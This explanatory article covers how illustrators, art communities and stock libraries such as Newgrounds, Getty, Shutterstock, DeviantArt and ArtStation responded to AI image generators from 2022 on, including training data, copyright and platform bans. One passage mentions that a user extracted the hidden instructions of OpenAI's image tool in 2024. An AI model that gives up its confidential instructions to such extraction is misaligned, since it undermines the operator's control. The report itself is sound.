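# How artists and image platforms responded to AI image generators, and what that predicts about more capable AI

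## Image generators and the trades they reached first

An image generator is an AI model that makes a picture from a written description. Research laboratories had been building such models for some years, but in 2022 several became available to the public, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Midjourney, and Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and run at home. Their pictures competed with the work of illustrators, stock photographers, and the concept artists who design characters and settings for games and films. The developers had trained the models on pictures from the web, mostly without asking the people who made those pictures.

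Artists, art-hosting websites and stock image companies responded to image generators with bans, reversals of bans, protests, lawsuits and licensing deals. The first bans came in 2022, and as of December 2026 the main lawsuits are still undecided. These groups encountered a capable generative model earlier than most professions did, so their experience may tell us something about how society will bargain over more capable AI. Much of the dispute is about what a generator does with a picture.

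### How a generator learns from captioned pictures

An image generator learns from pictures paired with short texts about them. The best-documented collection of such pairs is LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022 and from which Stable Diffusion learned. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built the collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web whose recent monthly snapshots each cover around 3 billion pages. Many web pages attach a hidden line of text, called alt-text, to a picture so that screen readers can describe it to blind users and search engines can index it. The team looked for pictures with alt-text and used that text as the caption.

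Alt-text is often junk, such as a string of keywords for search engines. The team therefore downloaded the pictures and used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each text fit its image. They discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which removed about 90 percent of some 50 billion candidates. This left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English captions.

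The filters checked file size, text length, duplication and how well the words matched the picture, but not who owned the picture. The team did score each pair for how likely it was to contain a watermark, the mark that picture libraries print across their previews, and left users to filter on that score. They published only links and captions, so anyone who wants to train on LAION-5B has to download the pictures from the original websites. Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using the dataset only for academic research. In the same paper, they reported that Stable Diffusion had been trained on parts of it and thanked Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, for financial support.

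Because LAION-5B was open, artists could look for their names in part of Stable Diffusion's training data. OpenAI had kept its training data private, so nobody outside could check what was in it. LAION's links were public, and in 2022 the software developer Simon Willison and a friend turned a sample of them into a search engine. According to Willison's *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, the sample held 12,096,835 images, about half a percent of the 2.3 billion the model was first trained on. Until the tool went offline in 2023, anyone could search the captions for a name or count the images from a given website.

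Training itself begins with a neural network, a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, the model weights, which start out random. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, published the method behind Stable Diffusion, and for each captioned picture it goes like this:

1. A separate program, trained beforehand, compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers that keeps what the eye notices and drops fine detail. At a compression factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64.
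2. The training program adds random noise to the grid, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing recognisable is left.
3. The network receives the noisy grid, the noise level and the caption, and computes an estimate of the noise.
4. The training program compares the estimate with the noise it really added and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

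In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ_θ(y))‖² ]

Here ε is the noise that the program added, z_t is the compressed picture at noise level t, y is the caption, τ_θ is a component that turns the caption into numbers, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. E is the average over all pictures, noise samples and noise levels, so the whole expression is the average squared error of the estimate.

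A network cleaning up a very noisy picture captioned "red barn in snow" makes smaller errors if its weights somehow encode what barns and snow look like. Over hundreds of millions of pictures, the weights come to link words to shapes, colours and textures, even though the formula contains nothing about drawing.

Earlier models of this kind worked on the pixels of full-size images, and training the strongest took 150 to 1,000 days of computation on a single graphics chip. Compressing images to a smaller grid first reduced the computation needed for training and use, which helped to put a good generator on home computers, where no company could withdraw it.

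### What a prompt does, and what a name does

To make a new picture, the program runs the process in reverse. It starts from a grid of pure noise and the user's text, called the prompt. The network estimates the noise and the program removes some of it, and they repeat this many times until the grid is clean. A decoder then expands the grid into a full picture. At every step, the network uses a mechanism called cross-attention to compute how relevant each word of the prompt is to each region of the unfinished picture, and adjusts its noise estimate accordingly. Some other generators build a picture piece by piece, as a chatbot builds a sentence, but they also learn from captioned images.

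An artist's name works like any other word. If many pictures on the web have an illustrator's name in their alt-text and share a palette and a way of drawing faces, training ties the name to both. A user who adds the name to a prompt for "a dragon over a harbour" pushes each step of generation towards that style. The result can be a picture that the illustrator never drew but that buyers might take for their work. If the name seldom appears in the captions, the push is weak or absent. In *When Machines Change Art*, Hertzmann lists this use of names among the harms that artists feared, along with loss of work and training without consent. He calls the fear legitimate but rejects the wider claim that AI will kill art.

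It is harder to say whether the model *contains* the illustrator's pictures. The campaign group Public Knowledge pointed out to the US government that Stable Diffusion's weights take up 4 gigabytes, while the pictures in the English part of LAION-5B take up around 80,000. That leaves fewer than two bytes for each picture, about enough for one or two letters, so the model cannot hold them all. But it can hold some. The US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) cites an experiment in which the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of a real person, produced a near-identical copy of a portrait from the training data. Researchers call this memorisation, and it is more likely when a picture occurs many times in the data or is very unusual.

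A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can make it harder for users to copy an artist's style by entering the artist's name, without retraining the model. Hidden instructions for OpenAI's image tool, which a user extracted in 2024, directed it to refuse requests for the style of any artist whose latest work dated from after 1912. People who download a model and run it themselves can remove such an instruction.

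### Three ways of earning from pictures

**Portfolio and community sites**, such as ArtStation and DeviantArt, let artists post work where peers and employers can see it. Artists mainly gain standing from them, in the form of followers, critique and sometimes a job offer. The sites earn money from paid memberships, advertising and a share of sales, all of which depend on artists continuing to upload. This put their managers in an awkward position in 2022, because AI users were also customers and uploaded a great deal, while longtime members regarded those uploads as made from their own stolen work. Portfolios were meant to be seen publicly, which also made the pictures easy to scrape, that is, to copy automatically and in bulk. One artist wrote to the U.S. Copyright Office that "all the art I posted online to build my career" was now open to theft.

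**Stock-image libraries**, such as Getty Images and Shutterstock, license ready-made photographs and illustrations to publishers, advertisers and small businesses. Contributors supply the pictures and get a share of each sale, which *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (Newton and Dhole, 2023) puts at 15 to 40 percent. A customer who can generate a picture of "colleagues laughing in an office" has less reason to license one. But the libraries also had contracts with their contributors and millions of carefully captioned pictures, which are what a developer needs for training. They could therefore make up for lost sales by supplying pictures to developers, though their contributors could not be sure of a share of that income.

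**Illustrators who live on commissions** sell pictures one job at a time to publishers, game studios, advertisers and private buyers. They have no catalogue to license in bulk and usually no employer, and new clients often come to them for a recognisable style. Hertzmann thinks the threat to livelihoods falls mainly on them and on concept artists, and much less on art in general. Some of their market was shrinking before 2022, which makes the generators' effect on income harder to measure. Newton and Dhole observe that online publications had already largely moved from freelance artists to stock photographs and embedded social-media posts.

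### Copying, licences and fair use

Copyright gives the maker of a picture, or whoever has bought the rights, control over copying, adapting, distributing and publicly showing it. A licence is permission to do one of those things, usually for money. A training licence permits a developer to train a model on a set of works.

Copyright protects particular pictures but not style on its own, so a painter may lawfully work in the manner of a living colleague, and a picture generated "in the style of" an illustrator infringes nothing unless it comes close to a specific work. This partly explains why artists' lawyers later sued over the copying that had made the imitation possible, although many artists felt most injured by the imitation itself.

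That copying happens in several places, which the U.S. Copyright Office takes one by one:

- In building the dataset, developers download the pictures, and each download is a copy even if they delete it afterwards. LAION says that it discarded the images after processing them. In the view of the Office, discarding makes no difference to whether infringement took place.
- In training, developers copy the dataset to fast storage and the program loads it in batches.
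- The finished weights count as a copy of a picture only if the model has memorised substantial parts of it. Whether and how often this happens is in dispute.
- An output infringes if it closely resembles a protected work, for example a film still or a cartoon character.

A developer can therefore be in the clear on its outputs and still in trouble over its training, or the reverse.

The main defence in the United States is fair use, a rule that permits some copying without permission. Judges decide case by case, weighing the purpose of the use (including whether it is commercial), the nature of the copied work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. The defendant has to prove fair use. Other countries have their own exceptions, some narrower and some written specifically for data mining.

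The trades described above come under the fourth fair use factor, which concerns market harm. The U.S. Copyright Office argued in 2025 that a flood of generated pictures could damage the market for the human pictures used to train the generators, even when no output copies a particular work, and admitted that this was "uncharted territory". Meta had told the office that the factor protects a work only against substitutes for that work, not against new competitors in general. On Meta's reading, most commission artists' losses would not count, because they lose future jobs rather than sales of existing pictures.

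If developers commonly pay to license training data, then training without payment costs copyright owners income, which weighs against fair use. A deal between a stock library and an AI company can therefore serve as evidence in someone else's lawsuit. But if courts hold that training is fair use, nobody needs to pay and the licensing market may never form. Several legal scholars complained to the Office that this reasoning is circular.

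### What "early warning" could mean

People who call the artists' experience an early warning may be making any of three claims, and each could be true even if the others are false.

**Artists felt the economic effects before others did.** Newton and Dhole made a similar argument in early 2023, when they compared illustrators with the weavers and shoemakers whom factories displaced and called the parallel "a vital glimpse into what may lie ahead". They argued from history and had no figures on what illustrators had lost. Testing the claim requires dated figures on orders, fees and job advertisements, for artists and for other occupations. The claim is wrong if artists' earnings held up, if the decline began well before 2022, or if another trade (translation is an obvious candidate) was affected as early or earlier.

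Even if artists were affected first, that would still be weak grounds for predicting the effects of more capable AI if the cause was specific to pictures. Buyers can judge an illustration at a glance and tolerate a wrong detail, and illustrators don't need a state licence. Little of this is true of surgery or bridge design. The early effect may also be a poor guide to the final one. Hertzmann notes that many portrait painters turned their studios into photography studios, and Newton and Dhole themselves cite a world market in handmade goods that had grown by more than 8 percent a year since 2002.

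On one reading, other institutions will repeat the sequence seen here, in which a ban gave way to something milder and protests, lawsuits and paid deals followed. Hertzmann gives this idea a longer history, arguing that new art technologies change art in consistent ways, starting with experiment and imitation of older forms and provoking a backlash from established artists. He notes that the UK Musicians' Union banned synthesisers and drum machines in 1982. He concedes that his examples lean towards inventions that succeeded.

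Trades that began with licensing deals, that wrote AI clauses into union contracts without ever banning anything, or where little happened would count against the claim. The sequence has to be fixed before anyone looks at the other trades, because almost any history will fit loose enough definitions of "ban" and "deal". Imitation is also a problem. If a publisher bans AI submissions because its editors read about an art site doing so, the two bans are one observation, and they are weak evidence of what an institution with no example to follow would do.

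**Other fields reuse the rules that artists and platforms worked out.** Candidates include the opt-out, which lets developers train on a work unless its maker objects; the opt-in, which requires the maker's agreement first; rules requiring people to disclose AI use; and the training licence. Evidence of reuse is a contract, statute or judgment that refers to the artists' version, copies its wording, or comes from the same negotiators.

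Proof that the rules for AI training came from elsewhere would count against the idea that other trades borrowed them from artists. The opt-out has a precursor in robots.txt, a file website owners have used since the 1990s to ask automated visitors to stay away. Courts hearing artists' cases may also borrow from other disputes. The first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use went against the developer of a legal search tool, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported in September 2026, and judges in the illustrators' cases can now consult it.

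## First bans, April to October 2022

### The releases

OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in April 2022, according to its own timeline (OpenAI, 2022). By 18 May, users had made over 3 million pictures, and the company was admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list (Jang, 2022, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*).

On 20 July OpenAI began inviting a million more people to use DALL·E and started to charge for it. Credits for 460 pictures cost $15, or about three cents each, and customers could reprint and sell whatever they made. *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) listed projects that users had in mind, including illustrations for children's books, characters for games and storyboards for films. Illustrators and concept artists make their living from these jobs. The company also offered subsidised access to artists who needed financial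 help. When it dropped the waiting list in September, over 1.5 million people were making more than 2 million pictures a day, according to *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

Midjourney, a small company, opened its generator to the public in July, according to the news report *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*. Stability AI followed with Stable Diffusion on 22 August. Willison (2022) contrasted it with DALL-E in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, writing that "they released the whole thing". People could run it at home on a graphics card with about 7 gigabytes of memory, and the licence allowed commercial use.

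Stability AI shipped a safety filter with its model, but users could change the filter's settings, and the licence made them responsible for using the model legally and ethically. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the model as a file that "compresses the visual information of humanity into a few gigabytes". Artists later accused the company of distributing compressed copies of their work in the model.

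### A prize in Colorado and a popular name

That summer Jason M. Allen, of Pueblo West, Colorado, won first place in the digital art category at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he had made with Midjourney. *Will AI destroy art?*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes the backlash, in which some artists and critics asked whether he had cheated. Allen was not conciliatory, saying "Art is dead, dude." Knight's *AI-generated images are drawing bans from some art communities* reports that Allen told the New York Times he had made his use of a generator clear and had broken no rules. Al Attar, writing on an American University of Beirut site, adds that by Allen's account the judges raised no objection.

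Around the same time, Twitter users attacked Charlie Warzel, a writer at The Atlantic, for illustrating a newsletter with an AI picture, according to The Decoder's *Image and art platforms ban AI images from DALL-E 2 and co* (2022).

Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of dragons, wizards and castles who has worked on Dungeons & Dragons and Magic: The Gathering, objected to the use of his name in prompts. *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (MIT Technology Review, 16 September 2022) cited figures from Lexica, a website that tracked over 10 million Stable Diffusion pictures and prompts. Rutkowski's name had been used as a prompt about 93,000 times, compared with around 2,000 times or fewer each for Michelangelo, Picasso and Leonardo da Vinci.

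The article gives several reasons. His style is striking, and much of his large body of work is online at high quality. Disco Diffusion, an earlier generator, offered his name as an example prompt, so part of the count may come from people copying it. He had also written English alt-text for his uploads to help blind visitors, and this helped link his name to his style.

Rutkowski searched for his own name to see whether a client had published one of his pieces, and found pictures that carried his name but weren't his. "It's been just a month. What about in a year?" he said, and predicted that he would no longer be able to find his own work online. This harms a painter whose clients come to him for a recognisable style, even before anyone cancels a job. The 93,000 prompts don't measure lost commissions.

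Artnet News' *A.I. Is Exploding the Illustration World* (2022) reported that Rutkowski wanted developers to leave living artists out of the training data. He did not blame the people typing his name. Artists had no working way to request removal, however. Carolyn Henderson, who manages the work of her husband, the painter Steve Henderson, told MIT Technology Review that she had emailed Stability AI asking it to remove his pictures and had received no answer. Stability AI's chief technology officer, Tom Mason, referred artists to LAION, a separate organisation, which did not immediately reply to the magazine. Copyright did not protect artists against imitation of their style, and some illustrators joined the Graphic Artists Guild, whose president told Artnet News that membership had risen over the previous few weeks because of AI.

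So in September 2022 artists could do little about training. The websites where they posted could still decide what to host.

### Four community sites

**Newgrounds**, which has hosted animation and art since 1995, acted first. In 2021 it barred pictures from Artbreeder, a tool that blends two images chosen by the user. It extended the rule to all generators in August 2022, according to DesignTAXI's *Online Art Communities Are Banning AI-Generated Works From Their Sites* (2022). Under its *Art Guidelines*, "AI-generated art is not allowed in the Art Portal", which is the site's main gallery. The rule is meant to "keep the focus on art made by people" and to keep computer-generated pictures from flooding the gallery.

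It allows exceptions. An artist may put an AI background behind a hand-drawn character if they disclose it, and may paint an original picture inspired by an AI one. Someone who traces over an AI picture should post the result on their blog.

The guidelines have similar rules about older tools. Newgrounds does not accept photographs or scenes assembled from other people's 3D models, and it says it grew stricter about one tool for making such scenes because people could "flood the Art Portal with renders". Its first rule is that uploaders must have created what they submit. Newgrounds could therefore ban AI pictures on principles it already had.

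**Fur Affinity**, a site for art about animal characters with human traits, followed on 5 September. It added AI pictures to the submissions it removes for lacking "artistic merit", according to Vice's *Furry Fandom Site Bans All AI Art*. The site said in its announcement that generators "sample other artists' work to create content" and that its goal was to support artists. It was also dealing with an account that kept posting pornography from a generator trained on pictures scraped from e621, another furry site.

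McNally's *Fur Affinity bans artworks generated by artificial intelligence programs* quotes a further reason from the site's owner, who goes by Dragoneer: the generators were "openly copying the signatures of the artists". A model trained on many signed paintings will tend to put a scrawl in the corner of a new one, because it has learned that paintings often have one there. The scrawl is a sign that signed work was in the training data, but not that the new picture copies a particular old one. One commenter under the article made much the same objection.

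Another commenter made a better argument for the ban by comparing AI pictures to tracing. Most furry art communities reject tracing without the original artist's permission, even when there is nothing wrong with the finished picture, because the tracer benefits from someone else's work. That objection doesn't depend on finding a copied signature or on copyright law.

**Inkblot Art** had just opened to the public when it tweeted on 9 September, without giving a reason, that it had "no tolerance for AI art". The next day it added AI pictures to the content it removes. DesignTAXI attributed the ban to the number of AI uploads, but a strict rule may also have helped the new site persuade artists to move there.

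On 14 September, **PurplePort**, a British site where more than 40,000 active members, including photographers and models, find each other, banned pictures made by typing a phrase into a generator. The ban would last "until further notice", its owner, Russ Freeman, wrote in a post quoted at length in Digital Camera World's *The war against the machines has begun*. He gave three reasons: such pictures contained too little human input, presenting them as human work was "somewhat deceitful", and they were so easy to make that they could crowd out people who had spent years learning. He had nothing against the technology and expected an exciting future for it, but told members that PurplePort was "simply not the venue for such things", according to PetaPixel's *Photography Website Bans AI-Generated Images From its Platform* (2022). Members could still use AI pictures as backgrounds, as they might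 use a bought texture, according to Đuđić Kalinin's *AI-generated images are now banned from photography website PurplePort*.

Three of these bans came within ten days of each other. The technologist Andy Baio had written about the first few on his blog, and by 13 September the technology press was reporting them as a group, so PurplePort and later sites had examples to follow. Newgrounds made its rule in 2021, so it offers the best evidence of what a site does without such examples.

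### The stock libraries

Getty Images announced its ban on 21 September. It was by far the largest company to announce one, with about 843,000 paying customers and nearly 500 million pictures and other files, according to Tech Brew (2022). Hyperallergic's *Citing Copyright Concerns, Getty Images Bans AI-Generated Content* reported that the company "will cease to accept all submissions created using AI generative models" and would remove earlier ones. The ban also covered iStock, a Getty brand. Within hours, Unsplash, a free picture site that Getty had bought the year before, announced a ban in very similar terms. Aldred, in *Stock photography sites shut down AI images*, attributes this to the shared ownership, so it makes sense to count these bans as one decision.

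Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, was worried about the legal status of AI pictures. If nobody owned the copyright in an AI picture, it was unclear what Getty would be licensing. And if the developer had trained the generator on other people's pictures without permission, a customer who used the result in an advertisement might be sued. Peters was not worried about a flood of uploads. He told Hyperallergic that the number of AI pictures in the creative library was "extremely limited", and he told The Verge that digital cameras and phones had already filled the world with images without hurting the business.

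Getty's customers pay partly for protection from such trouble. DesignTAXI's *Getty Images Moves To Ban AI-Generated Content From Its Stock Library* explains that the company asks for signed releases covering the people and property in its pictures, which AI pictures lack. Peters would not say whether anyone had already challenged the company over AI pictures. Getty also had an interest as an owner of photographs, and it later sued Stability AI.

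Getty told contributors that they could still submit 3D renders and use editing software such as Photoshop, according to PetaPixel's *Getty Images Ban AI-Generated Pictures, Shutterstock Following Suit* (2022). About a year later, Adobe built its own generator, Firefly, into its software, and Getty told contributors that its ban on AI-generated images covered those features too, according to PetaPixel's *Getty Specifically Calls Out Adobe Firefly in Its Latest Rejection of AI* (2023).

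Shutterstock removed AI-generated pictures without announcing it. A search there for "AI-generated" had returned well over 18,000 results, according to *Getty Images Slams Down on AI-Created Images, Others Following* (Jukic, 2022). Late on 19 September, the results for "Midjourney" shrank to mostly photographs of the company's logo, though some pictures tagged "AI generated" stayed up, according to Vice's *Shutterstock is Removing AI-Generated Images*. Shutterstock did not answer Vice's questions and had no written rule against AI pictures.

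Despite its headline, Digital Camera World's *Getty and Shutterstock are the latest platforms to ban AI-generated images* reported that Shutterstock had not explicitly prohibited them. Shutterstock was probably still deciding on its policy, and in October it announced that it would sell AI images itself (Domus, 2022). The Digital Camera World article also counted over 400 results for "Midjourney" on Adobe Stock, which was still selling them.

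### Which reasons moved which sites

The sites gave three kinds of reason for their bans: protecting a community of makers, stopping a flood of uploads, and avoiding legal risk.

| Site | Date in 2022 | Protecting makers | Stopping a flood | Avoiding legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newgrounds | August | yes | yes | no |
| Fur Affinity | 5 September | yes | no | no |
| Inkblot Art | 9–10 September | no reason in its tweet | no reason in its tweet | no reason in its tweet |
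| PurplePort | 14 September | yes | yes | no |
| Shutterstock | from 19 September | no public statement | no public statement | no public statement |
| Getty Images | 21 September | no | no | yes |

The exceptions mostly fit the sites' stated reasons, which suggests those reasons were sincere. Newgrounds and PurplePort allowed AI backgrounds. A site worried about lawsuits would have forbidden them, because an AI background can infringe copyright as easily as an AI figure. Newgrounds cares about who made a picture, and it also turns away 3D scenes built from other people's models because the uploader did not make them. Getty, which is concerned with who has the rights to a picture, made a point of reassuring contributors that 3D renders were welcome.

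Of the three, the flood of AI pictures is the hardest to check. Newgrounds and PurplePort wrote about it mainly as something to prevent. The Decoder reported complaints that AI pictures were swamping DeviantArt and ArtStation, without figures. But a commenter under McNally's article looked for AI pictures on e621, which had not banned them, and found practically none. None of these accounts is a measurement. Still, a site could reasonably act before the flood arrived, since a person with a generator can make hundreds of pictures in the time an illustrator needs for one.

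The reason for a ban also affects what could end it. Getty's legal concerns would weaken if courts settled the law, or if a developer trained only on licensed pictures and promised to cover customers' legal costs. Neither change would matter to Newgrounds, because a generator trained only on licensed pictures still isn't a person. The Newgrounds ban has lasted, and in March 2024 the site added a way for users to report AI submissions, according to a user's post on leaf.dance. But Getty's ban was also still in force in 2023, so a ban made for legal reasons isn't necessarily short-lived.

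None of the bans stopped developers from training on artists' work. Fur Affinity objected that generators relied on artists' pictures, but deleting AI uploads did not stop anyone from scraping its members' galleries. The bans protected artists' space on these sites but did not address Rutkowski's complaint.

### pixiv labels instead

The two largest portfolio sites, DeviantArt and ArtStation, had taken no position on AI-generated images by mid-September, although members were asking them to. People using image generators were also putting the sites' names in prompts, adding "trending on ArtStation," for example, to get a more polished picture.

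pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing illustrations, chose a different course. In October, after what it called a surge of inquiries, pixiv (2022) announced three changes that would start late that month:

- Uploaders would be able to mark their own work as AI-generated.
- Users would be able to filter marked work out of their searches.
- AI work would have its own rankings.

The company said it had no plans to ban AI pictures completely. It compared AI to drawing software and 3D tools and thought it could be "a valuable ally to creators". It called the changes provisional and said it was still studying the legal and ethical questions. The announcement contained no rule about training data.

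Pixiv's label applied to work made entirely or mostly by AI. A hand-drawn character in front of an AI-generated background would probably not need the label, though Newgrounds would require a note.

pixiv's approach deals with the flood fairly directly. Separate rankings mean that a thousand AI pictures don't push a human illustrator down the main list, and viewers who dislike AI work can avoid it. People who use generators openly also have somewhere to post, which a ban denies them. For an artist who thinks that the pictures are built on stolen work, it offers much less, because the site goes on hosting them. Researchers later measured how the arrival of AI pictures affected pixiv's human artists.

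The label is weak because it depends on the uploader. Anyone who wanted a place in the main rankings had a reason to leave it off, and the announcement mentioned no check or penalty for missing labels.

### What a ban could enforce

The sites with bans had the same difficulty. Getty relied on users to report AI pictures, and PurplePort also asked its members to report them. Getty said it was working on filters with the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that develops ways to record where a digital file came from. Peters told CNET that removal would be "an ongoing effort".

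In the meantime, the easiest AI pictures to find were those whose uploaders had described them honestly, since a search for "Midjourney" finds a picture only if someone typed the word into its description. After the Getty ban, Jukic's searches there for "midjourney" and "AI-generated art" returned nothing, but "AI art" returned well over 1,000 results, most of them presumably digital art by people. Someone would have had to look at each one to find any AI pictures, and could still have missed some. Jukic thought that most AI photographs of the time had visible distortions, but that illustrations could be hard to tell apart from human work.

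In October, an artist known as @ato1004fd spent 11 hours drawing a character from the game Genshin Impact on a livestream. Before the artist finished, a viewer took an image from the stream and completed it with NovelAI, a subscription service that can rework an uploaded picture. The viewer posted this version first and accused the artist of copying it. Other users sided with the artist, and the viewer eventually deleted their account, Artnet News reported. The artist had a recording of the whole process. The dispute would have been much harder to settle with only the finished file and perhaps some sketches, which is all most illustrators have.

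If Getty had run an automatic detector across its library of nearly 500 million files, even an error rate of one in a thousand human-made pictures would have wrongly flagged almost half a million of them.

How much this matters depends on what the ban is for. A site that wants to stop a flood of generated images can look for accounts that post hundreds of polished paintings a week, without having to judge each picture. Bans were probably most effective for this purpose, and sites could tell honest users of generators, who tagged their work, to post it elsewhere. An image library that wants to avoid lawsuits is in a worse position, because a single generated picture that it misses can lead to one, although it can at least show that it banned such pictures.

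A rule that allows only human work creates a different problem for community sites. It gives members a reason to suspect one another, and the people they wrongly accuse are artists the rule was meant to protect. In *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI*, Revoy (2026) collects dozens of comments from several social media platforms that accuse him of using AI or wonder whether he did. He draws his comics by hand and publishes time-lapse recordings of the work.

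## Reversals and protests, October 2022 to 2023

### Shutterstock picks a generator

Shutterstock (2022) announced on 25 October 2022 that it would sell AI-generated pictures, five weeks after it began quietly removing them. Customers would soon be able to type a description on its website and receive a picture from DALL-E. The company would refuse pictures from every other generator, according to the Zimbabwe Independent's *Shutterstock will start selling AI-generated stock imagery with help from OpenAI*, reprinted from The Verge.

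Shutterstock had been selling pictures and their descriptions to OpenAI as training data since 2021, about a year before it took down Midjourney pictures in September 2022. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this data "critical to the training of DALL-E".

In its *Content Policy Updates* for contributors, Shutterstock conceded that running an AI image generator while refusing contributors' AI pictures may "seem contradictory", and gave two reasons for refusing them. Contributors must prove that they own what they submit, and no individual can own a picture that draws on the work of many artists. Shutterstock also cannot tell which model made an uploaded picture, so it cannot ensure that the artists behind it are paid.

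The ownership argument applies just as well to a DALL-E picture. The payment argument does distinguish DALL-E from other generators, because Shutterstock knew what it had sold to OpenAI and was setting up a fund to share the income with contributors. But OpenAI kept the full training data private, and calling Shutterstock's data "critical" doesn't mean that all the training data came from Shutterstock. The Verge's reporter also pointed to a simpler motive, which was to steer customers to Shutterstock's own tool by refusing other generators' pictures. The tool's pictures would compete with the contributors whose work had helped to train it.

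### DeviantArt's first day with DreamUp

DeviantArt, which had more than 60 million registered members, launched its own generator, DreamUp, on 11 November 2022. DreamUp ran on Stable Diffusion. Members got five free prompts, and paying subscribers got 50 to 300, according to DeviantArt's *Create AI-Generated Art Fairly with DreamUp*.

Moti Levy, the chief executive, told Gizmodo Australia (2022) that uploads tagged as AI art had risen by 1,000 percent in four months and that the site already held tens of thousands of them. Liat Gurwicz, the chief marketing officer, called a ban "a temporary Band-Aid". She said staff would have to decide whether a hand-drawn picture with an AI background counted as AI. Newgrounds and PurplePort already had rules for such pictures.

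DeviantArt presented the launch as a step forward for artists' rights and introduced two new controls with it. A flag on each picture marked it as off limits for training by outside developers. Artists could also fill in a form asking DeviantArt to block their names in DreamUp prompts, and staff would review each request by hand. The illustrator RJ Palmer complained that the form was obscure and that a review took ten days.

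The argument was mostly about the opt-out flag, which was off at launch. Members had to switch it on one picture at a time, although many had uploaded thousands. DeviantArt told them that anything faster was too complicated, according to Artnet News' *DeviantArt's New A.I. Generator Angers Artists*. Another illustrator, Nicholas Kole, threatened to deactivate his account unless the site opted out whole galleries by default. Less than 12 hours after the launch, DeviantArt opted out every picture on the site by default.

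Artnet News dates DreamUp's launch to 9 November, but Popular Science's *DeviantArt's AI image generator aims to give more power to artists* places both the launch and the reversal on Friday the 11th. The complaints collected in Know Your Meme's *DeviantArt Users Irate As Site Introduces AI Art Generator 'DreamUp'* also date from the 11th. DeviantArt's tweet about the new default is dated the 12th, possibly because of time zones.

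Many people believed that DreamUp was learning from members' uploads. DeviantArt wrote that it had never used them to train DreamUp or added them to anyone else's training data. The flag only concerned what outsiders might collect in future. Stable Diffusion had already learned from pictures across the web, probably including DeviantArt's, and Plagiarism Today's *Lessons from DeviantArt's AI Debacle* pointed out that the model had no way to unlearn them. Ian Fey, who deactivated his account, complained mainly that the company had built a paid product on a model already trained on artists' work without their consent.

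Many members remained dissatisfied even after the default changed within hours, Artnet News reported. The illustrator Steven Zapata told the publication that the launch "smells of desperation to stay relevant in the machine-learning gold rush".

### Clip Studio Paint and Adobe Stock

Celsys makes Clip Studio Paint, a drawing program popular with comic artists. On 29 November it announced an experimental palette that would generate pictures with Stable Diffusion, due in an update on 6 December. In *Clip Studio Paint to include experimental image generator palette in Winter Update* (2022), Celsys said it would use no customer data for training, survey users after the release, and remove the palette from that version once the next one came out. It also admitted that it could not rule out the pictures infringing other people's rights.

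Three days later Celsys cancelled the palette and apologised. In *Clip Studio Paint will no longer implement an image generator function* (2022), it wrote that it had been "so preoccupied with how generative AI technology could be used creatively" that it had lost sight of what its core users wanted. It said users objected to training on work without the artist's agreement, feared that viewers would take anything drawn in Clip Studio Paint for AI work, and wanted the company to improve existing features first. Celsys promised not to add image generators "that present this kind of concern", which left room for one trained differently.

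Adobe went the other way on 5 December, when Adobe Stock began openly accepting AI pictures if contributors labelled them. It had already been selling some without a public policy. Mat Hayward, announcing the change to contributors, wrote that the tools could help them "continue to create amazing content" (*Announcing the Adobe Stock policy on generative AI content*, 2022). Sarah Casillas, a senior director, told Axios that the AI pictures Adobe had quietly tested beforehand had been "performing well" (*Adobe will sell AI-made stock images*, 2022).

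Getty had refused AI-generated images in September because of legal risk, and the law had not changed since. Adobe sold them and handled the risk by contract. Contributors had to affirm that they held the rights to their submissions, and Adobe promised to cover buyers if someone sued.

Customers and contributors criticized the new policy over the following months. In April 2023 one asked for a search filter to hide AI work, which buyers had already requested often. In June another objected that Adobe was training its own generator, Firefly, largely on Adobe Stock. If the library contained pictures made with Midjourney or Stable Diffusion, Firefly could learn indirectly from the unlicensed work that Adobe said it avoided. Adobe kept the policy and was still accepting labelled AI pictures in June 2026.

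### The ArtStation protest

Art directors at game and film studios use ArtStation to find people to hire. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, bought the site in 2021. AI pictures began to appear on its front page in early December 2022.

On 9 December Dan Eder complained on Twitter about AI-generated pictures. He enjoyed using Midjourney, but he thought it "beyond disrespectful" to show a prompted picture beside work that had taken hundreds of hours. On 12 December Imogene Chayes posted to her portfolio an image by the illustrator Alexander Nanitchkov that showed a red prohibition sign over the letters "AI", above the words "No to AI generated images". Kole posted it the next day and called on ArtStation to adopt an official policy. By then the image took up most of the site's trending page, according to the day-by-day account in Know Your Meme's *ArtStation Anti-AI Protest*. A screenshot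 of the page by the artist Logan Preshaw collected 99,500 likes on Twitter.

The Decoder's *Artists fight "Trending on Artstation" by trending on Artstation* put the number of protesters in the hundreds. 80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images* put it in the thousands, as Artnet News later did. The protesters posted one picture many times and crowded other work off the front page, roughly what they feared people with generators would do.

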